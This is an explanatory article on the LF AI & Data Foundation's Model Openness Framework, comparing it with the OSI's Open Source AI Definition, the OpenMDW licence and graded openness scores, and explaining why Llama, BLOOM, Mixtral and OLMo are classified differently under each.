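# The LF AI &amp; Data Foundation's Model Openness Framework and the dispute over what counts as open-source AI

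## What is the Model Openness Framework, and what problem was it built to solve?

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) rates machine-learning models by which of their parts the developer has released and under what licences. Models that qualify fall into one of three classes, which from lowest to highest are Class III (Open Model), Class II (Open Tooling) and Class I (Open Science). The framework comes from the LF AI & Data Foundation, a non-profit within the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI and data projects. In its annual report for 2024, LF AI & Data (2025) counted 67 projects and 75 members, with Nvidia, Microsoft and Databricks among the new members. The Generative AI Commons, a group within the foundation that anyone may join, develops the framework. Forrester, a market-research firm, offers its clients an unrelated framework with a similar name.

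### Why "open source" became unclear

For ordinary software, the term "open source" has a settled test. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains a written definition and a list of licences that meet it. A developer who publishes a program's source code under one of those licences has released open-source software, but adding a restriction such as a ban on military use disqualifies the program.

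Developers of an AI model write code that defines its architecture, then run training code on large datasets to produce the weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how the model behaves. They also produce test results, reports and descriptions of the data. They can release any of these components separately, but usually release little beyond the architecture and final weights. Anyone can download and run the resulting open-weight model, or fine-tune it by training it further on new data, but outsiders cannot inspect the original training data or repeat the training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-OSS as an example of an open-weight model and reserves "open source" for a release of the whole production workflow, including training data.

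Licences add a second difficulty. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, argue that open-source software licences suit the architecture, which is code, but fit the weights badly, because weights are data. They call the legal consequences an untested grey area. Some developers write their own licences, which list forbidden uses or ban training other models on the model's output. White and colleagues use an older software term, "source-available", for public files whose licence restricts what people may do with them.

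Openwashing is the practice of presenting a model as open or open source when its licence or the parts released do not support the claim. White and colleagues attribute some of it to confusion about licences. They cite a finding that about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, had no licence, which leaves users without clear permission to do anything with them. They also describe people who fine-tune a model released under a restrictive licence and then republish it under a permissive one, although the original terms do not allow that. Anyone who relies on the permissive licence may be unknowingly breaking the original one.

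### Two measurements in place of one

A model can therefore fall short in two largely independent ways. GPT-OSS has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, but no public training data. Another developer might publish every dataset but forbid commercial use. White and colleagues object that "open" covers both cases, so they distinguish completeness from openness. Completeness is how many of the parts produced during development the developer releases. Openness is whether each of those parts has a licence without restrictions. LF AI & Data's requirements document that followed the paper, *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), defines an open licence as one allowing "unrestricted usage, study, modification, and redistribution for any purpose".

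Completeness runs over 17 components, and each class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | Components this class adds | What the class should let others do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture; final parameters; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Use, change and redistribute the model; build products; fine-tune |
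| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training process; check benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate parameters; model metadata (optional) | Audit the model from end to end; reproduce a similar one |

A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, performance and risks, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset. Inference code runs the finished model. Intermediate parameters are snapshots of the weights taken during training, which let researchers follow how the model developed. The number of components varies. The paper's licence table and the foundation's online tool both use 16, which the table reaches by counting final and intermediate parameters as one item.

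The accepted licences depend on the type of component. Code needs a licence approved by the OSI, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. The preferred licence for documents is CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. For data, it is CDLA-Permissive-2.0, the Linux Foundation's data licence. Weights count as data, but the framework also accepts OSI-approved software licences for them because many developers already use those. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) recommends licensing weights under OpenMDW, a newer Linux Foundation licence that covers all of a model's parts together.

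A model qualifies for a class only if the developer releases every component required for that class under an accepted licence. White and colleagues take this rule from the open-source movement, where software either is open source or is not. They say that the classes measure completeness among releases that have already passed the licence test, and warn readers against treating them as a gradient of openness. They note that an earlier gradient approach counted GPT-J and BLOOM, two language models from research collectives, as open. They accept GPT-J as open but call BLOOM source-available because its licence restricts use.

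This describes the rule correctly, since no amount of published data makes up for a restrictive licence on the weights. Elsewhere, though, the paper uses looser language, referring to a model's "location on the spectrum" and to "increasing degrees of openness", and describing the online tool as producing an openness score. A reader who sees a ranking from 3 to 1 under the name "Model Openness Framework" will probably take it for a gradient, despite the paper's advice.

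### One release, step by step

Suppose a fictional laboratory releases a language model called Heron-7B. The laboratory would begin White and colleagues' seven-step procedure by listing everything that went into the model. It would then match each item to one of the framework's components and note the item's licence.

| Component | What the laboratory publishes | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Code | Apache 2.0 |
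| Final parameters | Weights file | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 |
| Technical report and evaluation results | One document | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Model card and data card | One document | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Training, inference and evaluation code | Code | MIT |
| Supporting tools | The laboratory's own tokenizer, which splits text into units | MIT |
| Evaluation data | Nothing; the report names well-known public benchmarks and their versions | Not applicable |
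| Datasets, preprocessing code, intermediate parameters | Nothing | Not applicable |

Every published item then passes the licence check. The missing evaluation data does not count against Heron, because the framework lets developers omit widely available benchmarks if they identify them precisely. Heron has everything required for Classes III and II, but it lacks the datasets, preprocessing code and intermediate parameters required for Class I, so the laboratory claims Class II.

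The laboratory then generates MOF.JSON, a structured text file that software can read. The file contains the framework version, facts about the release (name, date, architecture, class and any model it derives from), and the location and licence of each component. White and colleagues make the file compulsory. LF AI & Data relaxed this to a recommendation in the specification's appendix, but the section on the file still uses "MUST". Finally, the laboratory enters Heron in the Model Openness Tool (MOT), the foundation's website for applying the framework, and copies a badge from there onto its project page.

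If the laboratory put Heron's weights under its own licence that forbids certain uses, Heron would no longer qualify for any of the three classes, even though the training code, report and cards would be as open as before. Class III requires openly licensed final parameters, and Classes II and I include every Class III requirement. If the laboratory withheld the training code instead, Heron would drop only to Class III.

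A model is harder to classify when the restrictive licence covers a less central component. If Heron's weights are open but its training code is licensed for non-commercial use only, one step of the procedure puts it in Class III, the highest class whose required components are all open. But the step before that rules out any class where licences are "incompatible", and another passage lets a developer drop to a lower class by removing a component, if everything left is open. On a strict reading, the laboratory would get no class with the restricted code online and Class III after deleting it, which would reward it for publishing less. The specification's wording favours the milder reading, in which Heron gets Class III with the code still online, because it applies the licence rule to the components that each class requires.

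### Who checks the claims

Developers classify their own models, and no central authority does it for them. The developer fills in the form, asserts the class and, according to White and colleagues, "must stand behind" it. Anyone who thinks the class is wrong can file a dispute through the tool or complain to the organisation that hosts the project. White and colleagues don't say who would settle a dispute, and the only penalty they name is damage to the developer's reputation.

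LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool* is good at the checks that can be automated. According to its documentation, it finds the licence that governs each component by looking first for one attached to the component itself, then for one covering all code, all data or all documents, and then for one covering the whole release. An open licence of the wrong type, such as Apache 2.0 on weights, passes with a warning. New entries are submitted as GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes that the tool's maintainers can accept or refuse, so someone at the foundation may look at them. But the documentation has no step for comparing an entry with the files that the developer published. The form also has no way to separate a careful data card from a useless one. This is a problem now that Osborne's slides define completeness as information that is thorough and well documented, whereas in the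 paper it meant only that the parts were available.

The foundation has not always described the classes as self-assessments. When the Beijing laboratory BAAI released Aquila-VL-2B, a model that handles images and text, LF AI & Data announced that it was the first model to have "earned" a Class I rating and captioned a screenshot of the entry "Class I Certification". This wording suggests an outside examination, which the written procedure does not provide for. In *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024), by contrast, the developers of the Moxin language model state that their own model reaches the highest class. They may well be right, and they did release training data, code and intermediate weights, but the badge would look the same if they were wrong.

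### The exception for training data

Training data is the part that developers hold back most often, and the framework's paper contradicts itself on whether that data must have an open licence. White and colleagues describe Class I as including raw training datasets under "any license or unlicensed", and their licence table likewise only recommends an open licence for data. In the limitations section, however, they write that the MOF "requires data to be open using an open license".

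The exception probably applies, since LF AI & Data kept it in the specification two months later. It is also practical. Developers who train on text from the web do not own that text and cannot license it, so a strict rule would leave very few large language models eligible for Class I. But the exception means that Class I requires training data to be public, not openly licensed, so outsiders may be able to download and study a model's data without having the right to share it.

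Later materials make the position less clear. Osborne's licence table from September 2025 lists only the preferred data licence for datasets, with no mention of unlicensed data. Arnaud Le Hors, an IBM engineer who edited the specification and co-chairs the Generative AI Commons, states in *MOT* (2026) that every component must have an open licence. The tool's documentation lists several special cases, but none for datasets. A developer with an unlicensed corpus could reasonably expect a model to qualify for Class I under the specification but be rejected by the tool.

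### Limits the authors admit

White and colleagues concede that the framework, which they designed for deep learning, does not carry over fully to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They also concede that it depends on honest reporting and on persuading developers who may not want to share their work without restrictions, and that commercial pressure and privacy concerns discourage sharing. They answer the complaint that a class reveals nothing about bias or safety by arguing that open models and data allow outsiders to run audits. They respond to the complaint that three classes are too crude by saying that the rubric may improve. They leave copyright in training data to courts and legislators, and encourage developers to use authorised material.

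Osborne, a co-author, later also raised two practical problems. Developers find the framework complicated, because each component needs a suitable licence and the licence files end up scattered around the project. Users mostly do not understand what the licences imply, and may not notice when one changes. This seems a serious admission, since the framework is meant to make openness easy to understand.

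*When Openness Fails* (2025) argues that the properties of a release, such as its licence and the parts available, do not always give people the practical ability to use or modify a model, because that also depends on the wider context and on who holds power in it. The paper does not single out the MOF, but the objection applies to any checklist of this sort. For example, the framework lists reproducing a similar model among the uses of Class I, but few people who download the files could afford the computing power to try.

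### Versions and uptake

LF AI & Data published version 1.0 of the specification on 17 December 2024, and it appears to still be in force. Le Hors presented the same three classes at Open Source Summit North America in May 2026, in a talk that Brockmeier (2026) covered in *MOT* for the Linux news site LWN. However, Le Hors marked supporting libraries as optional, while the specification requires any that the developer wrote. LF AI & Data calls the framework "constantly evolving" on its website.

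Uptake of the framework is hard to measure. Le Hors's slides don't include the size of the tool's catalogue or the number of models in each class, so the evidence is limited to individual cases. Moxin's developers continued to follow the framework when they extended the family to models for images and robot actions, in *Open-Source Multimodal Moxin Models with Moxin-VLM and Moxin-VLA* (2025). NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, lists *The Model Openness Framework* in its 2025 programme. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) adopts the MOF to address openwashing. In its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), the British industry body OpenUK includes the MOF among the component-by-component approaches it thinks are likely to work better than a single definition. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that NVIDIA plans to use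 OpenMDW for future models, but OpenMDW is a licence, and using it doesn't commit the company to any MOF class.

The most informative case is *MultiFinBen* (2025), a financial benchmark that applies the framework to the models it tests. It says that few models advertised as open meet even Class III, usually because they lack a permissive licence. It then places most of the tested models in Class III and one, llava-v1.6-vicuna-13b, in Class II. The Class II rating is hard to reconcile with the framework's licence rule, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, and White and colleagues name the Llama 2 licence among those that are not open source.

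## How does the framework relate to the Open Source AI Definition?

In early 2024, before White and colleagues had published their paper, the OSI used the framework's component list as its starting point in drafting the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). The OSAID is a pass-or-fail test for AI systems.

The OSI's definition for software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. Nobody had settled on the equivalent for an AI model, and the discussion had stalled over whether it included the training data. The OSI decided to ask people who build and use AI systems which components they needed.

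### The vote on components

In February 2024, four workgroups each examined one system: the language models BLOOM, Llama 2 and Pythia, and the computer vision software library OpenCV. The Open Source Initiative names 32 members in its account of the process. Some had a stake in the system they were examining. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, and three of the six in the Pythia group worked for EleutherAI, which created Pythia. The Pythia group also included Cailean Osborne, an Oxford researcher and co-author of the MOF paper.

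Members voted on whether each component listed in a pre-release version of the MOF is needed to use, study, modify and share an AI system. They initialed their votes on a public spreadsheet. The Open Source Initiative then compared each component's vote total with the mean across components, μ.

| Votes | Label | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2μ | Required | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; model architecture; model parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
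| 1.5μ to 2μ | Likely required | Data preprocessing code |
| Probably μ to 1.5μ | Maybe required | Training datasets; testing datasets; usage documentation; research paper |
| 0.5μ to μ | Likely not required | Datasets for validation and benchmarking; code for evaluation; model card; remaining documents about the data |
| Under 0.5μ | Not required | None |

The OSI's description of the thresholds skips the range from μ to 1.5μ, but "maybe required" presumably belongs there.

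This method ranks components against each other. If every member had voted for every component, each total would have equalled μ and the OSI would have marked nothing as required. The result therefore shows that members ranked training data below training code, but it does not show that most of them considered the data unnecessary.

Members of the Llama 2 group could also vote -1, which the other groups could not, and this discrepancy only came up on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum in September 2024. The OSI then removed the negative votes, recounted, and reported the same results. The recount doesn't address critics' objections that voting was the wrong method and that the selection of volunteers was biased. The OSI replies that it wanted a signal of priorities, which people could then criticise in public.

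The OSI also says that it drew the line between "likely required" and "maybe required" arbitrarily. It wanted to test whether a definition that left out the datasets would let in models, such as Llama, that the OSI considered clearly not open source. The vote is therefore fairly weak evidence for leaving the datasets out.

### From the vote to version 1.0

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) put the recommended components into draft 0.0.6 on 10 March 2024, eleven days before the MOF paper came out. Draft 0.0.7, released in April, included a checklist that the OSI credited to the paper. The checklist required the code for preprocessing data and for training and running the model, but made the datasets optional. It instead asked for "data transparency", meaning descriptions of where the data came from, what it covered, and how the developer had labelled and cleaned it.

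In draft 0.0.8, the Open Source Initiative renamed this requirement "Data information" and set the standard that a skilled person should be able to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data". By draft 0.0.9, in August, the checklist had become a separate document.

The OSI released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Its text doesn't mention the MOF. The Open Source Initiative requires three things of a machine-learning system:

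- **Data Information.** The developer must describe all the training data, including any that it cannot share, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it.
- **Code.** The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
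- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights. The text mentions snapshots from key stages of training as something that this "might include".

The Open Source AI Definition requires an OSI-approved licence for code and "OSI-approved terms" for data information and parameters. The OSI chose the looser phrase because the legal status of weights is unsettled.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) bases its final checklist on the MOF paper. Datasets, the research paper, the technical report and the data card, previously optional, are now in a required group for data. However, a developer who withholds the datasets can still pass if the other documents contain the necessary information. The OSI calls the checklist "a learning tool" and says it is not a manual for evaluating systems. The MOF therefore shaped the drafting but has no formal role in deciding what the Definition means.

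### Where the Definition falls among the classes

The checklist compares the Definition's requirements to "a bar overlayed on the MOF range of classes" but doesn't specify where the bar falls. The two component lists give a reasonable idea of its position.

| Component | MOF class that adds it | Treatment under the OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture; final parameters | III | Required |
| Technical report; data card | III | Can supply the Data Information |
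| Model card; evaluation results | III | Optional |
| Training and inference code; supporting libraries and tools | II | Required |
| Evaluation code and data | II | Optional |
| Data preprocessing code | I | Required |
| Research paper | I | Can supply the Data Information |
| Datasets | I | Description and sources required; files not required |
| Intermediate parameters | I | Named as an example only |

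Class III falls well short of the Definition because it includes no training code. Class II comes closer but lacks the preprocessing code, which appears only in Class I. Class I also requires the datasets themselves, which the Definition does not. No class matches the Definition exactly, and it seems to fall between Classes II and I. This placement is inferred from the lists, since the OSI describes the Definition as a bar but doesn't say where it falls among the classes.

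Heron-7B, the fictional model that reached Class II, would fail the Definition because its laboratory withheld the preprocessing code. If the laboratory then published that code and a full account of the training data, Heron would probably meet the Definition, provided that the OSI accepted the licence on the weights. But it would remain in Class II because the datasets and intermediate parameters would still be missing, so readers could not tell the two releases apart by class alone.

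A Class I model should usually meet the Open Source AI Definition. Under the checklist, publishing the datasets is enough to satisfy the data requirements, but the files alone may not show how the developer obtained, selected or labelled the data. A developer that publishes its datasets with poor documentation could therefore fail to meet the Definition as written.

### The dispute over training data

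The Open Source Initiative says its position on training data was the most contentious outcome of the drafting process. In its published list of objections, critics argue that developers should make all training data openly available because people need it to understand and improve a model. Some critics also want others to be able to reproduce the system from the original data, scripts and logs. A milder proposal would let developers publish synthetic data when they cannot release the originals.

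The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) main reply is that such a rule would exclude whole fields. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical AI as the chief example, because privacy rules prevent developers from sharing patients' data. Indigenous knowledge can have similar protection, and a work in the public domain in one country may still be under copyright in another. The OSI wants developers who can't share their data to describe it thoroughly enough that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' data.

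A second argument is that a dataset's legal status can change. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about draft 0.0.8, gives the example of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. The Pile went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, but appears to be legal to share in Japan. If the Definition required the dataset, would Pythia be open source only in Japan? Would a model stop being open source when its dataset disappeared, and what would happen to the applications built on it? Federated learning also leaves no single dataset to release, because it trains a model on data held in many places without collecting it.

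The OSI rejects synthetic data as a general solution because it is expensive and untested at scale. The OSI also argues that proprietary developers can train on material they cannot share, so a rule requiring the release of all training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

These are good reasons not to require every dataset, though they are much weaker for data that a developer could lawfully publish but prefers to keep private. The OSI's documents are inconsistent about such data. The FAQ says that open training data "must be shared" and counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form for modification. The Definition requires only a description of the data and a list of what others can obtain. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) also interprets the text as not requiring developers to provide training data. A company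 that kept shareable data private would not meet the FAQ's standard, but could reasonably argue that it had met the Definition.

The disagreement also depends on which freedom matters most. The OSI's case for not requiring training data is strongest for the freedom to modify, since developers can fine-tune a model without its original data. But the OSI concedes that training data is important for studying a system, which is another of the four freedoms the Definition promises. Without the data, a researcher looking for copied text or biased examples would have to rely on a description, which may not be detailed enough. The OSI says it will review legal documents but not individual AI systems, so it would not check whether a system's description is adequate. The MOF has the same gap because developers classify their own models.

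Some of the Definition's supporters, like its critics, would prefer fully open data. The Open Source Business Alliance, quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations*, supports the Definition as a pragmatic approach but says that fully open data would be an even better foundation.

### The Linux Foundation's own definitions

LF AI & Data published two definitions of its own while the OSI was still working on the OSAID, so before 28 October 2024. Ibrahim Haddad, the foundation's general manager, presented them as an extension of the MOF.

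An "open source AI model" includes the architecture as source code, the weights, and information about the training data, all under licences that let anyone use, change, share and sell them without restriction. An "open science AI model" adds the source code, training data, configuration files, research and documentation needed to reproduce a similar model.

The first definition doesn't require training code, so it is weaker than the OSAID. It resembles Class III without the evaluation results and model card. Haddad says that LF AI & Data will expect its own community model projects to meet this definition, so a project could satisfy its host foundation's definition of open source but fail the OSI's. The second definition is stricter than the OSAID because it includes the training data. It also seems stricter than Class I, because it calls for licences to that data, while the specification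 allows unlicensed datasets.

Haddad calls the foundation's work narrower in scope than that of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), since it covers models and not whole systems. The conflict remains because the OSI applies the same requirements to systems, models and weights, and says that "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and code used to produce them.

The endorsers that the Open Source Initiative announced with version 1.0 included Mozilla, SUSE, Bloomberg and the Eclipse Foundation, but not the Linux Foundation, which does not appear to have endorsed the Definition since. Osborne endorsed it as an individual, and the Open Source Initiative lists Linux Foundation employees among those who took part in the drafting in a personal capacity. Some companies complained that the process moved too fast for them to agree on an official position. That may explain some absences,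 but the Linux Foundation also had its own, weaker definition by then.

### OpenMDW, a licence that grew out of the framework

The two organisations have since cooperated more closely on licences. The OpenMDW licence responds to the complaint that the MOF's component-by-component licensing is complicated. In *For Approval*, the Linux Foundation's submission of OpenMDW to the OSI, Dolan (2026) says that academic researchers who wanted to follow the MOF asked for one licence to cover a whole release. The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation released version 1.0 in 2025. In *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW*, Caldeira (2025) presented it on LF AI & Data's blog as the sequel to an introduction to the MOF.

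The short licence covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models and whatever related data, documents and software the provider supplies under it. Recipients may do anything with these materials under the provider's copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. Anyone who redistributes them must include the licence and any notices of origin. The licence places no restrictions on a model's outputs, which some commercial developers try to control.

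Recipients lose all their rights if they sue anyone claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a similar suit against them. Version 1.0 applied this rule only to patent suits. Version 1.1, released in May 2026, added copyright suits after feedback from corporate lawyers.

A developer can apply OpenMDW to a full Class I release or to little more than the weights, so users cannot tell from the licence whether the training code is available.

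Publishers have adopted the OpenMDW licence quickly. Dolan lists 19 NVIDIA models under version 1.1, along with models from Arcee AI and Poolside. ByteDance, BAAI and IBM have used version 1.0. The day after version 1.1 came out, Atkins (2026) announced in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that Arcee's entire Trinity family would move to it. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the licence's own website, counted 48 groups of models and releases from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August.

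### The OSI's review

The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 on 13 August 2026. The Open Source Initiative had encouraged the submission, according to its member newsletter *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026).

The first objection came within an hour, on the OSI's public mailing list. In *For Approval*, Fontana (2026) of Red Hat pointed out that widely used open-source licences end a user's rights if the user files a patent suit, but not a copyright suit. Suppose a programmer finds that a model reproduces their code and sues the company that released it. Under OpenMDW, they would lose their licence to the model and to any related software that came with it. Many open-source developers already believe that AI companies have misused their work, so the example is realistic. Fontana later corrected one detail, noting that under the Mozilla Public License a patent suit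 can end a user's copyright licence too. OpenMDW is therefore new mainly in letting a copyright suit trigger the loss of rights.

Pamela Chestek, a lawyer, objected to another paragraph, which makes recipients "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) argued that a court could read this as a duty. A provider could then end a company's licence for failing to clear the training data, even though clearing it is impossible if nobody knows what the data was. She would not tell a user that such a licence was acceptable.

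Dolan answered both on 20 August. He cited an older OSI-approved licence, the OCLC Research Public License 2.0, which ends when a user sues a contributor over any kind of intellectual property. He admitted he was not familiar with it, so it is a weak precedent. He also argued that the programmer in Fontana's example could still sue, win damages and even stop distribution of the model. He thought an exception for good-faith suits would not work because every plaintiff claims good faith. He added that each release is a separate agreement, so a suit over one model would not affect others the same company had released separately.

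This limits the damage, but the clause still discourages valid claims. A small company that had built its product on the model would have to risk that product to sue.

On Chestek's point, Dolan said that the paragraph only allocates risk and creates no duty, and compared it with similar wording in Apache 2.0. In a later message in *For Approval*, he offered to add this interpretation to the licence's FAQ, noting that a new version of the text would not apply to models already released. The FAQ would help, but the Linux Foundation does not provide NVIDIA's or ByteDance's models, and those companies could argue for a different interpretation in a dispute.

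Participants also disagreed about the standard for approving licences. McCoy Smith, in a message Fontana quotes, said the OSI judges AI licences against both its software definition and the OSAID. Fontana replied that the OSI must also consider whether a licence provides "software freedom", even if the licence breaks no specific rule. In another message, which Dolan quotes, Fontana opposed any looser standard for AI licences because developers can use OpenMDW for ordinary software.

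Approval of OpenMDW would give developers who follow the MOF a single licence that meets the OSAID's requirement for OSI-approved terms. A release without training code or Data Information would still not qualify as open-source AI under the OSAID. In its newsletter of 16 September, the Open Source Initiative said that working out how its licences and processes apply to AI "will be messy", and announced no decision on OpenMDW. It is unclear whether it has reached one since.

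## Is Llama open source, and why do the tests disagree about other models?

Llama, Meta's family of language models, is not open source under the OSI's definitions. Its licence also disqualifies it from every MOF class, and it ranks low on the main graded scale. The tests disagree about models that are open in some respects but not others. BLOOM's developers published its data and code but restricted how people may use the weights. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, has a permissive licence, but its training data and training code are secret.

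### Scoring openness by degrees

The graded scale comes from Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), two language scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, they argue that openness is composite, because a model has many parts, and graded, because a developer can release each part fully, partly or not at all. They found 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers advertised them as open, and judged each one on 14 dimensions, using only what its makers had published. An open dimension earns 1 point, a partly open one 0.5 and a closed one 0, for a maximum of 14. Anyone can propose a judgement with a link to the evidence, and an expert reviews it before it goes online.

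The paper demonstrates the method on Llama 2 and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions. These are their scores on the project's public leaderboard, as it stood when a newer index replaced it:

| Group | Dimensions | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (6) | Source code; base training data; base weights; instruction-tuning data; tuned weights; licence | 5 | 1 |
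| Documentation (6) | Code documentation; architecture; preprint; peer-reviewed paper; model card; datasheet | 6 | 1.5 |
| Access (2) | Software package; API (access through another program) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total (14) | | 12 | 3 |

BigScience, the research collective behind BLOOMZ, released the code for training, tuning and running the model and described the data in detail. Its peer-reviewed papers also cover the carbon footprint of training. For Llama 2, the only code Meta shared was scripts for running the model. Meta described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and did not disclose the million or more human comparisons it used for fine-tuning. Users had to request access before downloading the weights, so even the weights count as only partly open.

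The highest-scoring text generator was OLMo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *How Open Are Open Models?*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, it was open on 12 dimensions and partly open on one, for 12.5 points. It lost a full point for having no peer-reviewed paper. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral in the lower ranks. Most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion was open in most respects.

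The scoring doesn't always follow the written rules. The paper's appendix gives a full point for base weights only if the training procedure is also fully inspectable. But the score table in OpenUK's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024), a copy of a Nature news story, marks Mistral 7B-Instruct as open on weights, closed on data and only partly open on code. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that their assessment of training data is fairly superficial, partly because developers combine and edit datasets in ways that outsiders can't retrace.

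### What a total can hide

Suppose a developer publishes and documents everything, but restricts use of the weights and releases only part of the work under an accepted licence. The release would score 13.5 out of 14, with 13 dimensions open and the licence partly open. It would still earn no MOF class, because all three classes require openly licensed weights.

The gap can be even wider for models such as BLOOM, whose weights are under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) that allows most uses but forbids a list of harmful ones. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse count a release fully covered by RAIL or OSI-approved licences as open, so a model that the MOF rejects could score a perfect 14. (The leaderboard nevertheless marked BLOOMZ as only partly open on its licence.) They consider RAIL licences desirable for any system above minimal risk, while under the MOF any restriction on use disqualifies a licence.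 Better measurement would not settle this disagreement about what openness is for.

A total score can also hide large differences between releases. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 both scored 4 points on the leaderboard, but Mixtral has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and Llama 3.1 has Meta's own. A company choosing a model for its product would probably care more about the licence than about anything else in the score. The individual judgements show this difference, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that users can weight the dimensions to suit their purpose.

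### Meta's claim to the term

Meta introduced Llama 2 in July 2023 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", and used almost the same words for Llama 3. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that Wired and Fortune repeated the label in their headlines. They describe "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model with benchmark tables that look scientific but never submits the work to peer review.

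Llama 2's licence requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. It also forbids the uses listed in an acceptable use policy. With Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta began withholding the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies based there. They may still use products that others build with those models. Llama 4 has the same exclusion, which covers all of its models because they are all multimodal.

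The OSI objected within days of Llama 2's release. The user threshold and the list of forbidden purposes violate the OSI's software definition, which forbids discrimination against groups of users and against fields of use. The OSI repeated the objection in February 2025, when it also cited the exclusion of Europeans. Meta's main reply came in October 2024, after the OSI released the OSAID. A spokesperson said there was no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier definitions did not capture the complexity of current models.

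This is a reasonable reply to the OSAID, whose treatment of training data remains contested even among the OSI's supporters, but it doesn't answer the objection to the licence. A ban on certain uses would disqualify an ordinary program from being open source too, and the complexity of AI models doesn't explain why a company with 700 million users should need permission.

In a guide comparing Llama 3.1 with BLOOMZ, Dingemanse (2024) concludes that Llama is not open source "under any reasonable definition of the term". Dingemanse also notes that the two models' licences, both restrictive, differ on labelling generated text. BLOOMZ's users must state clearly that the text comes from a machine, while Llama's users must only avoid presenting it as human writing. A company could therefore publish Llama's output without a label, provided it never claimed a person wrote it.

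Meta has close ties to the Linux Foundation. In 2022 it transferred PyTorch, its machine learning library, to a new body there and became a founding member. These ties don't seem to have made the MOF more lenient, since the Llama 2 licence doesn't meet its requirements. LF AI & Data also advises people avoiding openwashed models to check that every component is accessible and appropriately licensed, and Llama would fail that check.

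Meta has since become more cautious about releasing models, though it still uses the term "open source". In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

### The OSI's review of 13 systems

The OSI tested its draft definition on real systems in 2024, mostly in May. Volunteers reviewed 13 that described themselves as open. The Open Source Initiative reports these results:

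- **Passed:** Pythia, OLMo, T5 from Google, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the research group LLM360.
- **Would pass with a different licence:** BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon.
- **Failed because required components were missing:** Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral.

Llama 2 is in the last group, so a new licence alone would not make it open source under the OSAID. Meta would also have to publish its training code and describe its data.

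The results are less firm than they look in the list. Most of the volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documents they needed. The reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, not version 1.0. LLM360 certified its own models, and two of the four people who reviewed Llama 2 worked for Meta. The OSI lists Arctic, OpenCV and Viking among the systems under review but gives no verdict on them. It does give one on StarCoder2, which is not among the 13 systems listed.

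A post on the OSI's forum, *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, attributes the trouble more to the checklist than to the definition's wording, because only the original developers know where everything is. The post adds that the Linux Foundation had the same problem and released the Model Openness Tool to address it. The OSI cites this difficulty as a reason for reviewing only licences.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were able to assess 46 systems partly because missing documents cause fewer problems under their method than in a pass-or-fail test. If a developer has published no datasheet, the model scores 0 for that dimension and the reviewer moves on. A pass-or-fail reviewer has to decide whether a required item doesn't exist or is just hard to find, and a mistake could change the verdict.

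### Four models under three tests

| Model | Leaderboard score (of 14) | OSI's 2024 review | MOF class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 12.5 | Passed | Probably Class I |
| BLOOM | 12 | Would pass with another licence | None, because the licence restricts use |
| Mixtral | 4 | Failed, components missing | Probably none, because Mistral does not describe the training data |
| Llama 2 | 3 | Failed, components missing | None, because the licence restricts use |

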